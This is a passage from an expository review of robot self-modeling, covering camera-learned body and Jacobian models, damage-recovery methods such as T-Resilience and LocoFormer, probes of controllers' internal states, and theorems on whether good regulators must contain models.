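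The researchers also added blur, random black and white dots, and graininess to the images. Each raised the body model's error three- to fivefold. Reusing the recorded image from the nearest posture, without any model, gave an error of 0.010, so a model trained on the noisy images was probably less accurate than this simpler method. Filtering the images reduced the model's error to between 0.0054 and 0.0064, close to the level without noise. The researchers matched the filter to the type of noise, which they knew because they had added it.

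Finding the right silhouette is even harder when other bodies are in view. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* has to pick out its own body before it trains a density and visibility model on it.

### A camera on the robot

A robot that walks away from its outside camera can no longer check its silhouette. Hu, Boyuan Chen and Lipson therefore put the camera on the robot, which has legs and 12 powered joints, in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022; published in *npj Robotics* in 2025). Because a first-person camera mostly shows the surroundings, their network learns a dynamics model, a model of how the body moves, rather than the body's shape. The researchers consider such models key to planning and to detecting and recovering from damage.

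They say the model was learned from that one camera, without prior knowledge of the robot's shape, kinematics or task. But people still decided what the network should predict, as with the 2019 arm.

### Robots without joint sensors

A soft robot may have no joints to measure. A rubber finger bends along its whole length, so a short list of angles can't describe its posture. In *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out the posture from the camera image instead of joint readings. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

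Their model predicts how each point on the robot would move if a motor command changed slightly. The table of these effects for a single point is its Jacobian. For the two-link arm at 30° and 45°, the effects of a 1° turn are:

| | Shoulder turns 1° | Elbow turns 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow moves | 0.3 cm left, 0.5 cm up | not at all |
| Hand moves | 0.8 cm left, 0.6 cm up | 0.5 cm left, 0.1 cm up |

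A Jacobian field, J, gives such a table for every point in space. The equation is δx = J(x, I) δu, where δu is a small change in the commands, δx is the resulting movement of point x, and I is the current image. The field also captures how the body fits together. In the example, the parts that respond to the elbow motor are exactly those beyond the elbow.

For training data, the researchers had each robot carry out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 depth cameras. After each change of command, standard software measured how the pixels had moved in every camera's view. The network received the image from one camera and predicted the robot's shape and Jacobians. The program used these to calculate how the pixels should have moved in another camera's view, and training reduced the difference between the calculated and measured movement. The method is the same as with silhouettes,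 except that it renders movement as well as shape.

Once trained, the robot needs only one camera. The controller starts from the desired movement in the image, searches for the change in commands that would produce it, applies that change and repeats the process with a new image, about 12 times a second. Li and colleagues tested this on four robots. One was a rigid hand with 16 joints that costs over $15,000. They used its built-in sensors only to check the results, and the errors were under 3° per joint and under 4 mm at each fingertip. Another, a $270 arm with loose, jerky motors, traced squares and letters in the air with an average error of less than 6 mm.

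They also glued a rod with 350 g of weights to a soft, wrist-like robot, so that it visibly tilted at rest. Without any retraining, the robot still came within about 7 mm of its target position. This is impressive, but it is partly due to the camera feedback, as was the 2019 arm's perfect score. The model had no data on the weights, but the controller could correct the position after every movement.

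The Jacobian field is also a more local model than an occupancy field. It requires an image of the current posture, so a planner cannot use it to check whether the elbow would hit something in a posture far from the current one. A camera is sometimes not enough. Li and colleagues note that an outside view of a legged robot may not show whether a foot is touching the ground, and the effect of moving the leg depends on that contact.

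MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* states that training requires no human supervision. People did not label the data, but they calibrated the 12 cameras and chose a safe range for each command. They also supplied the goals by operating the robot remotely and recording videos of the movements it should repeat.

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) replaces the recorded videos with videos of the task generated by an AI model. A network then works out which commands would move the robot from each image to the next. The network predicts movement directly in the image rather than through a 3D shape, so it can be much larger. But without a 3D shape, the network lacks the information a planner would need to check for collisions.

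### A good picture with the wrong joints

Most of these networks don't explicitly represent where a joint is or which way it turns. If a network has learned this, the information is somewhere in its weights. Chen and Tan's October 2026 model returns to an explicit description. It represents the robot's appearance as a cloud of small coloured blobs, assigns each blob to a rigid link, and gives each joint an axis with a measured position and direction.

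To find a joint's axis, the robot moves that joint and keeps the others still while an outside camera tracks a marker on the hand. The marker moves in an arc around the axis, so a few of its positions are enough to calculate where the axis is. Images from the same kind of test show which blobs move with the joint and therefore lie beyond it.

This model predicted the position of a real arm's hand better than the standard model did, but the test covered only postures in which every joint was within 20° of zero. People supplied the joint order, the joint readings, the marker, calibrated cameras and a ready-made program that separated the arm from the background.

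Chen and Tan included the marker because they found that the quality of a model's predicted images was a poor guide to the accuracy of its kinematics. They compared two models of a simulated arm, one whose joint axes came from images alone and one whose axes came from measured hand positions. The quality of the predicted images differed by just 0.55 decibels, or about 13% in squared pixel error, but the image-based model misplaced the hand by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the other. When the researchers changed the background from white to black, the less accurate model got the better image score, although neither arm had changed.

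This is partly because some movements barely show in the images. One link of the arm is nearly a plain cylinder, so it looks almost the same after turning about its own axis. Chen and Tan had to mark that link out separately because they could not tell from the images whether it had moved. For three of the 12 joints in a simulated four-legged robot, the wrong axes even matched the images better than the true ones.

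This matters for the silhouette models because Hu and colleagues measured their accuracy by comparing images. The low image error shows that the model can draw the arm, but not how close the hand will come to a target. The spiral is better evidence because the real arm had to carry out the movements.

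## Can a robot recover from damage without modeling its body?

A damaged robot can often recover by finding a movement that still works, without diagnosing what broke. Since 2013, researchers have built robots that recover this way from lost legs or jammed joints. These robots still depend on information about their bodies, which may take the form of a simulation of the intact robot, a collection of gaits computed with such a simulation, or the weights of a trained controller.

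### Keeping the old model

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, worked with a six-legged robot that had three motors in each leg. They gave its program a physics simulation of the intact robot, and the program never updated it. After damage, the simulation is wrong about many gaits but still right about others. If the robot has lost a middle leg, for instance, a gait that holds that leg in the air should go about as far as the simulation predicts. T-Resilience searches for gaits of this sort:

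1. The program generates 100 random gaits, each described by 24 numbers.
2. It picks one at random, and the real robot walks with it for three seconds while a camera on its back measures the distance.
3. The program records the gap between the real distance and the simulated one. It then refits a function that predicts this gap for any gait from the times at which each simulated foot touches the ground.
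4. It improves the gaits for 40 generations, favoring those that go far in the simulation, have a small predicted gap and differ from the rest. Then it returns to step 2.

After 25 rounds, the robot tries the gait that went furthest in simulation among those with a predicted gap below 10 cm. It then keeps whichever gait did best in its real tests.

Suppose the middle right leg is missing. A gait that relies on that leg might cover 70 cm in the simulation but 10 cm in reality, while a gait that keeps it raised might cover 50 cm in the simulation and 48 cm in reality. After a few such tests, the function predicts large gaps between simulated and real distance for gaits in which the middle right foot touches the ground, and the search moves away from them. The program stores what it has learned about the damage in the function's weights for that foot, without explicitly recording that the leg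 is missing.

The researchers tried five kinds of damage, from an unpowered leg to the loss of two legs. An ordinary six-legged gait carried the intact robot 78 cm in three seconds and the damaged robot 26 cm at best. T-Resilience's gaits covered a median of 30 to 65 cm, depending on the damage. Each run of T-Resilience took about 20 minutes, including just over six minutes of physical tests.

The old model also guarded against measurement errors. A simpler trial-and-error search sometimes settled on gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance traveled. T-Resilience rejected such gaits because the measured distance differed from the simulated one.

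The program did worst when the robot lost a hind leg. About half of the test gaits tipped the robot over, and the program ignored those tests, so it had little to learn from. It did not perform significantly better than the simpler search. Koos and colleagues concede that an updated self-model would help in a case like this, where the body's balance has changed too much.

Koos and colleagues also ran their own version of the 2006 remodeling method on the same robot. It needed only 3.6 minutes of physical tests, but computing brought each run to about 250 minutes, and it found no gait that the researchers counted as working. Even on the intact robot, where there was no damage to diagnose, T-Resilience's gaits went 6 to 19 times as far as the remodeling version's, which the researchers put down to differences between the simulation and the real world. T-Resilience tried gaits on the robot throughout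 its search, while the remodeling version planned its gaits entirely in simulation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of diagnosing damage from the effect of testing gaits on the robot. It also included only five runs for each kind of damage. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, using remodeling to correct the simulation and T-Resilience to search it.

### Thirteen thousand gaits prepared in advance

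T-Resilience starts its search after the damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues did most of the search beforehand in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015). Their robot also had six legs and 18 motors, and their program first built a map of different ways it could walk.

The map sorts gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The program rounds each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations for six legs. It repeatedly takes a gait from the map, changes it slightly and simulates the intact robot walking with it to find its combination and speed. The program stores the new gait if the map has no gait for that combination or only a slower one. After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held around 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

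When the robot's speed drops, it tries the most promising gait in the map and measures the real speed. The program then corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. After a single test, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction = speed in the map + similarity × (measured speed − speed predicted for the tested gait)

Suppose a gait with a mapped speed of 0.32 m/s manages only 0.05 m/s on the damaged robot:

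| Gait | Similarity to gait A | Speed in the map | Prediction after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 1 | 0.32 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| B | 0.8 | 0.31 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| C | 0.1 | 0.27 m/s | 0.24 m/s |

Gait B was second best in the map, but it uses the legs in much the same way as A, so after A fails the robot lowers its prediction for B too and tries C next. The real program also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

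The robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait when it had a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, or one or two missing legs. It then walked at 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s when intact. With an ordinary gait, the damaged robot walked at 0.05 m/s or less. The same method let an eight-jointed arm drop a ball into a bin after 14 different combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually within 30 seconds.

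These times exclude the two weeks of computing that the designers have to do once for each type of robot. Cully and colleagues also removed the map and ran the same kind of search directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, but it found no working gait. The robot therefore relies heavily on earlier results from a simulation of its intact body, even though it never diagnoses its damage.

Trying gaits prepared for the intact robot works only if some of them also suit the damaged one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), which favors diagnosing the damage, makes this point about a related method, Reset-free Trial and Error. It argues that the condition is met mainly by complex robots, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A six-legged robot can walk without using one of its legs, but the two-link arm from the earlier examples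 needs its elbow.

### Controllers that adapt as they walk

A robot that slips on oil may fall in less than a second, too soon for eight trials. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) therefore moved the learning into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries out movements and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They rewarded walking forward smoothly and with little effort.

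Training took place in a simulator, in two phases. In the first, the simulator varied the load on a four-legged robot, the strength of its 12 motors, and the friction and height of the ground. One network compressed these conditions from 17 numbers to eight, and the controller received the eight numbers along with the joint readings. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so in the second phase another network learned to estimate the eight from the last half-second of sensor readings and commands. This is possible because the same command moves a heavily loaded leg less than an unloaded one. On the real robot, this network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the controller issues commands 100 times a second.

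The eight numbers don't correspond to particular facts about the body. A heavier load and weaker motors might both make the robot sag, for example, and the controller doesn't need to distinguish between them if the same correction works for both. When Kumar and colleagues instead had a network estimate the original 17 numbers, which was harder, the simulated robot succeeded in 56.5% of tests, compared with 73.5% for the eight-number version. A controller given the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%, so an exact description of the body added little for walking.

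That experiment covered loads and slippery floors but not broken legs. Motor strength varied by only 10% either way in training. According to the review in *FT-WBC* (2026), later work on walking robots moved from a few known faults to a wider range of predefined ones, and then to faults absent from training.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), of the robotics company Skild AI, report the most striking results of this kind in *LocoFormer*. They trained a single controller on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The controller can use about 18 seconds of history, including earlier falls, instead of half a second.

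They then changed the bodies of real robots that the controller had never met:

- When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after two to three seconds. No robot in training had three legs.
- When they cut off the lower legs, the robot stepped in place at first. It then began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward. The main text puts this at seven to eight seconds, although a caption gives "tens of seconds".
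- A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third, because the controller kept its record of the earlier attempts.

Liu and colleagues present these as demonstrations and report neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. They tested the controller more systematically in simulation, where it covered an average of 96% of the distance to its goals on ten robot designs that were not in training. Another controller, which received a description of each body but had a much shorter memory, covered 78%. Because the two controllers differed in both respects, the result shows that a long memory can make up for a missing description, but it does not show that a description is useless.

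Size and generality alone don't make a controller adaptable. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a test in which one joint of a robot arm locks temporarily, then works normally again. The longer the joint stayed locked, the less often the model completed its task afterwards, because the arm had drifted away from the expected positions.

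Researchers have begun to add fault correction to such models, using methods that require different amounts of information. *CAPABLE* (2026) compares several. One earlier method, DEFT, requires an explicit description of the body, while another, J-PARC, learns from examples in which the faulty joint is labeled. CAPABLE needs neither and learns from task rewards and from predicting the arm's physical behavior. However, it still relies on part of an ordinary body model, because it uses the arm's current Jacobian, the table of how each joint moves the hand, to turn its estimate of the fault into a correction.

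### Reading the body out of a controller

A controller that walks differently on each body must be responding to some difference between the bodies. It may have an implicit model, which is information about the body stored in the controller's internal states rather than in a separate model component. Researchers look for one by training a probe, a small function that predicts a property such as mass from those internal states, while keeping the controller fixed.

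Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained controllers with a memory for the two-legged robot Cassie. In simulation, they varied 61 physical properties, including the masses of the robot's parts and the position of its pelvis's center of mass. They did not give the controllers these values, but found that the controllers' memory encoded important physical properties, inferred from past sensor readings.

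The memory also seems to have helped. In simulated tests with ten different sets of physical properties, these controllers walked for more than 40 seconds on every set, while controllers without a memory, trained on the same variations, averaged about 22 seconds. But the comparison doesn't show which remembered information made the difference. A record of a body's recent movements contains information about that body, though the controller may not use it well. *DMAP* (2022) makes the same point about simulated animals and walkers. The body's properties affect every movement, so a network may be able to infer them from 30 recent steps.

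In LocoFormer, Liu and colleagues examined the controller's internal states without training a probe for any particular property. They averaged the states of one layer while the controller ran four humanoid designs. The averages started out similar but separated into distinct clusters within five seconds. The controller's state therefore depends on which body it is driving, but the clusters don't show whether the state represents leg length, mass or just a suitable rhythm.

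Probes also find information about things outside the body. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) recovered the shape of the ground, foot contacts and outside pushes from a walking controller that had no camera. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) used a robot hand's memory after five seconds to predict whether the block it was turning was larger or smaller than average, and was right in 80% of cases. An implicit model may therefore mix information about the body and its surroundings, as the eight numbers in Rapid Motor Adaptation do by design.

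Sometimes a network contains information about the robot's body because researchers supplied it or trained the network to represent it. The internal states in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) cluster by robot, but the network receives a description of the robot's body at every step. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) could read the robot's physical state and the terrain from a walking controller's layers, up to the one before its output, but they had rewarded the network during training for making these quantities recoverable. The controller did well without receiving the reconstructed values as inputs. This is evidence that a useful estimate doesn't need its own component, but not that learning to walk would have produced the estimate without that reward.

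A probe that finds information in a controller's internal state also doesn't show that the information affects behavior. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined two robot policies that often failed to go for the object named in their instructions. Probes could identify the named object from the policies' internal states with almost perfect accuracy, so the information was present but did not reliably guide the movement. A better test would be to change the internal state and see whether the robot moves differently. If altering the part that encodes leg length made an intact robot walk as though its legs were longer, that would be good evidence that the controller uses an implicit body model. Theorems about whether capable agents must contain models don't settle whether a particular controller uses one.

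### Finding the missing leg with one sensor

Some researchers still prefer to identify the damage first. ELIXIR Lab's *Embodied Self-Identification and Damage Recovery in Reconfigurable Robotics* gives the main reason, which is that a robot can use an updated body model to replan its gait, arm movements and routes around obstacles.

*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025), from the same research program, describes a method that detects damage to a six-legged robot using a single inertial sensor on its body. The sensor measures how far the body rolls, pitches and turns. In a healthy robot, roll and pitch vary by less than 5° within half a second. If the variation stays above that for two seconds, the software reports damage.

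To find the damage, the program represents the body as 18 bits, one for each link in each leg. If a link is missing, everything beyond it is missing too, so a leg with three links has four possible forms and the six legs together have 4⁶ = 4,096. The program simulates ten candidate bodies walking with the robot's normal gait and compares their motion with a recording of the damaged robot. It keeps the five that match best, replaces the rest with altered mixtures of those five, and repeats this for 20 generations.

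Comparing raw sensor signals would be unreliable, because a short delay could put the correct body's simulated sway out of step with the recording and make that body look like a worse match than a wrong one. The program therefore removes fast vibrations, keeps the strong, slow movements and gives both signals the same starting point.

The method identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests and took about nine and a half minutes. It succeeded in all 14 tests with two damaged legs but in only two of the four with one. The robot walks on alternating sets of three legs, and damage to one leg can tilt the body much as damage to another leg in the same set does. In both failed tests, the program identified a healthy leg in the same set as the damaged one. A movement chosen to distinguish the two legs, like those in the 2006 experiment, might have prevented the error, but Farghdani and colleagues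 wanted to avoid extra movements that could harm the robot further.

The program was also poor at counting the links a damaged leg had lost, because a short stump that never touches the ground hardly affects the body's motion. The researchers had also locked the "missing" links out of the way instead of removing them, so the real robot carried weight that the simulated one did not. The method still correctly identified the damaged legs on a 7° slope covered with sand and rocks. But it only diagnoses damage, and the researchers left recovery to future work.

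### Which method for which robot?

The published times measure different things, so they need some care:

| Method | Where the body information is | Tests after damage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koos and colleagues, T-Resilience | Simulation of the intact robot, plus a function that predicts its errors | 25 short walks | About 20 minutes |
| Cully and colleagues | Map computed from a simulation of the intact robot | 8 trials (median) | 66 seconds (median), after two weeks of computing |
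| Liu and colleagues, LocoFormer | Weights and internal states of the controller | None, unless the robot falls | Seconds, after very large-scale training |
| Farghdani and colleagues | Updated list of links | One recording of normal walking | About 9.5 minutes, for the diagnosis alone |

A robot that must stay upright needs a controller that adapts from recent history, because no other method in the table works within seconds. Cully and colleagues' method suits a robot that can tolerate a few failed attempts and has one well-defined goal, such as walking fast.

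An explicit body model is more useful when the robot has many different tasks. Cully and colleagues' map lists walking speeds, so a planner can't use it to predict whether a damaged leg will hit a rock. With an updated body model, the planner can predict this and other things that nobody had in mind when the robot broke. It can also rule out targets that the damaged robot can no longer reach, whereas a trial-and-error search might keep attempting them.

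An explicit body model also helps people who have to repair or certify a robot. A technician can check a statement that the third leg is missing, but can do little with a cluster of internal states or Rapid Motor Adaptation's eight numbers. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* reports that safeguards for robots that update themselves largely overlook changes to the body. A safety check on such changes would be much easier to write if the robot kept an explicit list of its links.

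Damage unlike anything in training or in the designers' plans is the hardest case, and no approach clearly handles it best. LocoFormer walked on three legs, but it had trained on an enormous variety of other bodies. T-Resilience and the map need no list of possible faults, as long as some behavior of the intact robot still works. Diagnosis can in principle handle a body for which no old behavior works, but only if the program can describe that body. The ones and zeros used by Farghdani and colleagues can describe a missing link, but not a bent one or a motor at half strength.

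A robot could stay upright with a fast adaptive controller and diagnose the damage while it limps. Farghdani and colleagues compare the damaged robot with simulated bodies that all use the normal gait, but an adaptive controller would change that gait within seconds. The diagnostic program would have to simulate the altered commands instead.

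## Do harder control problems call for a self-model?

There are two arguments for giving a robot an explicit model of its body, although controllers that adapt as they walk seem to show that it can manage without one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a separate model became more valuable as robots gained joints. According to a family of theorems, the oldest from 1970, any good enough controller must contain a model of whatever it controls.

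### The same data, used in two ways

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared two ways of learning to walk from the same amount of data. They tested both on six simulated robots, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot called Ant. In the first method, they trained a controller directly on the data with reinforcement learning. In the second, they used the data to train a dynamics model, then trained the controller on that model.

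The model's state consisted of each joint's position and speed, the body's velocity in three directions, and its roll and pitch, which makes 29 numbers for a robot with 12 joints. The researchers supplied the reward, which for walking was forward speed. Practice on the model needs no more data from the robot, so it can run for a million steps even if the robot moved for only a few thousand.

The researchers then calculated how much better the model-trained controller did, as a percentage of the directly trained one. With 1,000 samples of data, the improvement rose almost in a straight line with the number of degrees of freedom. The fit had an R² of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect line. (The caption to the graph gives 10 samples instead of 1,000.)

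They also tried both methods on a real robot with four legs and 12 joints. They collected 6,000 samples from it, in attempts of 100 steps each, while a motion capture system recorded its position and orientation. The controller trained on the model performed 3,000% better than the other.

### Six bodies and a weak baseline

With only six robots, the R² of 0.90 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.99. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that the increase in complexity alone explains 90% of the improvement, but their robots differed in more than the number of joints. A humanoid, for instance, falls over more easily than a four-legged robot. A cleaner test would have added joints to one body and kept everything else the same.

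The percentages can also be misleading. Suppose a simple robot walks 10 cm after direct training and 40 cm after practicing on a model, an improvement of 300%. If a more complex robot walks 1 cm after direct training and 31 cm after practicing on a model, the improvement is 3,000%, although the gain is still 30 cm and the final distance is shorter.

The real robot's 3,000% figure is probably a case of this, because the directly trained robot never walked forward. The researchers also compared simple wave-like gaits with and without a self-model. With these gaits, the robot could make some progress without the model, and the model's advantage was smaller.

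Other direct methods need much less data. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a real legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes from about 20,000 samples, without a dynamics model. After five minutes, or roughly 6,000 samples, it was inching forward unsteadily. The robots and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a stronger baseline would probably have made the 3,000% figure much smaller.

### Does the advantage grow with the body?

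There is strong evidence that models reduce the data needed for learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods do better when interaction with the environment is scarce or expensive. But this benefit doesn't depend on having a body. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, reports a maze test in which a direct method needed 531,000 steps of experience to learn the best route. Dyna, the family of methods that Kwiatkowski and colleagues later used, needed 62,000 steps but about six times as much computation.

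It is less clear that the advantage keeps growing as robots gain joints. *TDMPBC* (2025) notes that model-based methods often need less data when there are many motors to control, but even the best of them struggle with humanoids that have dexterous hands. A body can therefore become too complex for both model-based and direct methods. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) reports that Dyna-style methods have limits in broader settings and calls for more varied benchmarks.

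Researchers are still pursuing both approaches for humanoids. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) uses one compact dynamics model for many tasks, while *FastDSAC* (2026) develops a direct method. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the 2022 comparison on many more bodies, using strong methods of both kinds.

Direct training has produced some of the best walking robots, including those that use Rapid Motor Adaptation and LocoFormer. But those controllers learned in simulators, and a simulator is itself a model of the body that engineers wrote in advance. The simulator makes training data easy to generate, which removes the main reason for learning a model.

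### The robot and the floor

The model in the 2022 experiments predicted how the body's velocity would change after a motor command. That change depends on the floor as well as the legs, so the model was not purely a model of the robot. If someone put the same robot on ice, the model would be wrong even though the body had not changed.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that complex organisms benefit from separating a model of the self from a model of everything else. Their method, however, separated the robot's motion from its task. This let the researchers change the reward to upward speed and use the same model to train a robot to jump, without collecting new data. They did not test whether a model of the body alone works better than a model of the body and the floor together. A test could move the robot to a new floor and measure whether it learns faster by keeping the part of the model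 that describes its body.

The experiments offer little support for Kwiatkowski and colleagues' suggestion that this kind of learning advantage may have contributed to the origin of human self-awareness. The researchers built the self-model in, so it didn't emerge under any pressure, and they measured distance and height but nothing like self-awareness. They attribute the benefit partly to the wide range of tasks, but they varied only the body when they measured the correlation. A program that learns a map of a maze also gets this kind of advantage, even though the map has nothing to do with self-awareness.

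### Must every good regulator be a model?

Experiments like these can show that a model helps, but not that every capable controller must have one. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove the stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, where a regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat.

Imagine an arm with a single joint that has to hold a tray level. The tray may be light or heavy, and the controller has three possible actions:

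| | Low torque | High torque | Motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tray | level | too high | resting on the table |
| Heavy tray | too low | level | resting on the table |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which is low when the outcome varies little and zero when it never varies. Their theorem states that the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. For example, the arm could use low torque for the light tray and high torque for the heavy one.

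The proof has two steps. If the regulator sometimes responds to the same tray with actions that lead to different outcomes, it isn't optimal, because it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the action with the more common outcome. If the actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator would use only one.

Conant and Ashby call the resulting function a model because the actions mirror the states, which is a very weak sense of "model". The function pairs the heavy tray with high torque, but it doesn't include what would happen at low torque, so a planner couldn't use it to compare the two torques.

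The function can even be constant. If the controller always leaves the motor off, the tray always rests on the table and the entropy is zero. This regulator is optimal by Conant and Ashby's measure, although it takes the same action whatever the load. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also object, in *General agents contain world models*, that the supposed model could be a constant function.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A regulator that passed its input on as its output could therefore count as a model. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper is also too strong, since they allow that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are more complex than they need to be.

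Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model in a more useful sense. Information has to arrive in two stages, with the second stage determining the task. The regulator has to act optimally while storing as little as possible between the stages. There must also be enough possible tasks that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator has to store exactly the probabilities that the first-stage information supports.

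A robot could meet these conditions if it gathered evidence about the length of its forearm before it received its task. It would have to remember how likely each length was, because any of that information might matter for the task. Those stored probabilities would be a body model, though few real robots act optimally or store only what they need.

### A doorstop with beliefs

A more recent version of the theorem covers agents with sensors, internal states and incomplete information. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a good regulator in terms of combinations of the agent's state and its environment's state. An observer decides which combinations are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are inside it.

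Virgo and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when an observer can consistently treat the agent's internal state as a belief about the environment. A belief here is a set of states the environment might be in. It must change with the agent's actions and sensor readings as sound reasoning would require, and it must imply that the agent's goal is always met. For example, if the arm's controller switches to a "heavy" setting whenever the tray sags, an observer can treat that setting as the belief that the tray is heavy.

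The theorem needs few assumptions, so its conclusion is modest. Virgo and colleagues point out that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop holds it. They accept that such models are trivial, and they think any model depends partly on how an observer chooses to interpret the system.

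Their result also does not single out self-models. An agent may regulate itself, as an animal regulates its body temperature, but the model the theorem guarantees is still a model of the environment.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that if an agent can achieve many different goals, an outsider could work out how its environment behaves just from its choices.

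They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action does in each state. The agent can see the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

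The agent doesn't choose at random, and it has a failure rate of at most δ. This means that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a one-jointed arm has a worn motor. When the arm is down, a push raises it with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Resting lets it fall back. The robot's goal is to make one of two statements true over ten pushes from the down position: either the arm rises at most k times, or it rises more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them, a push for "at most k" and a rest for "more than k". The chances are:

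| k | At most k rises | More than k rises | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

An optimal robot switches from one bet to the other at k = 7. It would switch there only if the probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so an observer who sees the switch learns roughly how well the motor works. More pushes would narrow the range.

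The robot doesn't have to be perfect. With a failure rate of 0.2, its chance of success at k = 6 must be at least 80% of 65%, or 52%. The worse bet has only a 35% chance of success, so the robot still has to choose correctly. With a failure rate of 0.5, either bet would be good enough at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch would be less informative. For a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the general formula limits the error to about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000.

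Only longer goals require a model. If the robot just has to raise its arm at the next step, pushing is the best action whether it works 10% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such single-step goals even though we can't infer any limits on these probabilities from its choices.

The proof assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, which is a demanding condition, although it uses only a few of these goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet this condition, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

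The theorem proves that the information is in the agent's behavior, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent may also lack information about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability. For example, a robot could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned how often a joint jams if the joint jams only once in 10,000 movements.

### Random choices and missing sensors

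A robot often can't see its full state, and many controllers choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could flip a fair coin to choose between the two bets each time. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would carry no information about the motor.

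The extension to missing information is more surprising. Suppose the one-jointed arm has no sensor, so the robot can't tell whether the arm is up or down. It can still commit to one of the bets, then push and rest at random until ten pushes from the down position have happened. This works as well as any other strategy because the goal has no deadline. Only choosing the right bet takes knowledge, so a robot that reliably chooses it must contain information about the motor that its sensors could never have provided. The theorem describes what a competent agent must contain, but doesn't explain how an agent could become that competent.

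Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state, which means the robot may achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals concerned only sensor readings, and the sensor always gave the same reading, the robot wouldn't need any information about the motor. The result might also not hold if there were a deadline, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

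The same paper shows that simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't choose at random. For example, the robot could choose between two goals, one failed push or several successful pushes in a row. If each push succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of a failed push is 30%, the chance of three successes is 34% and the chance of four is 24%. An optimal robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but prefers one failure to four successes. From these two choices, we can infer that the success probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

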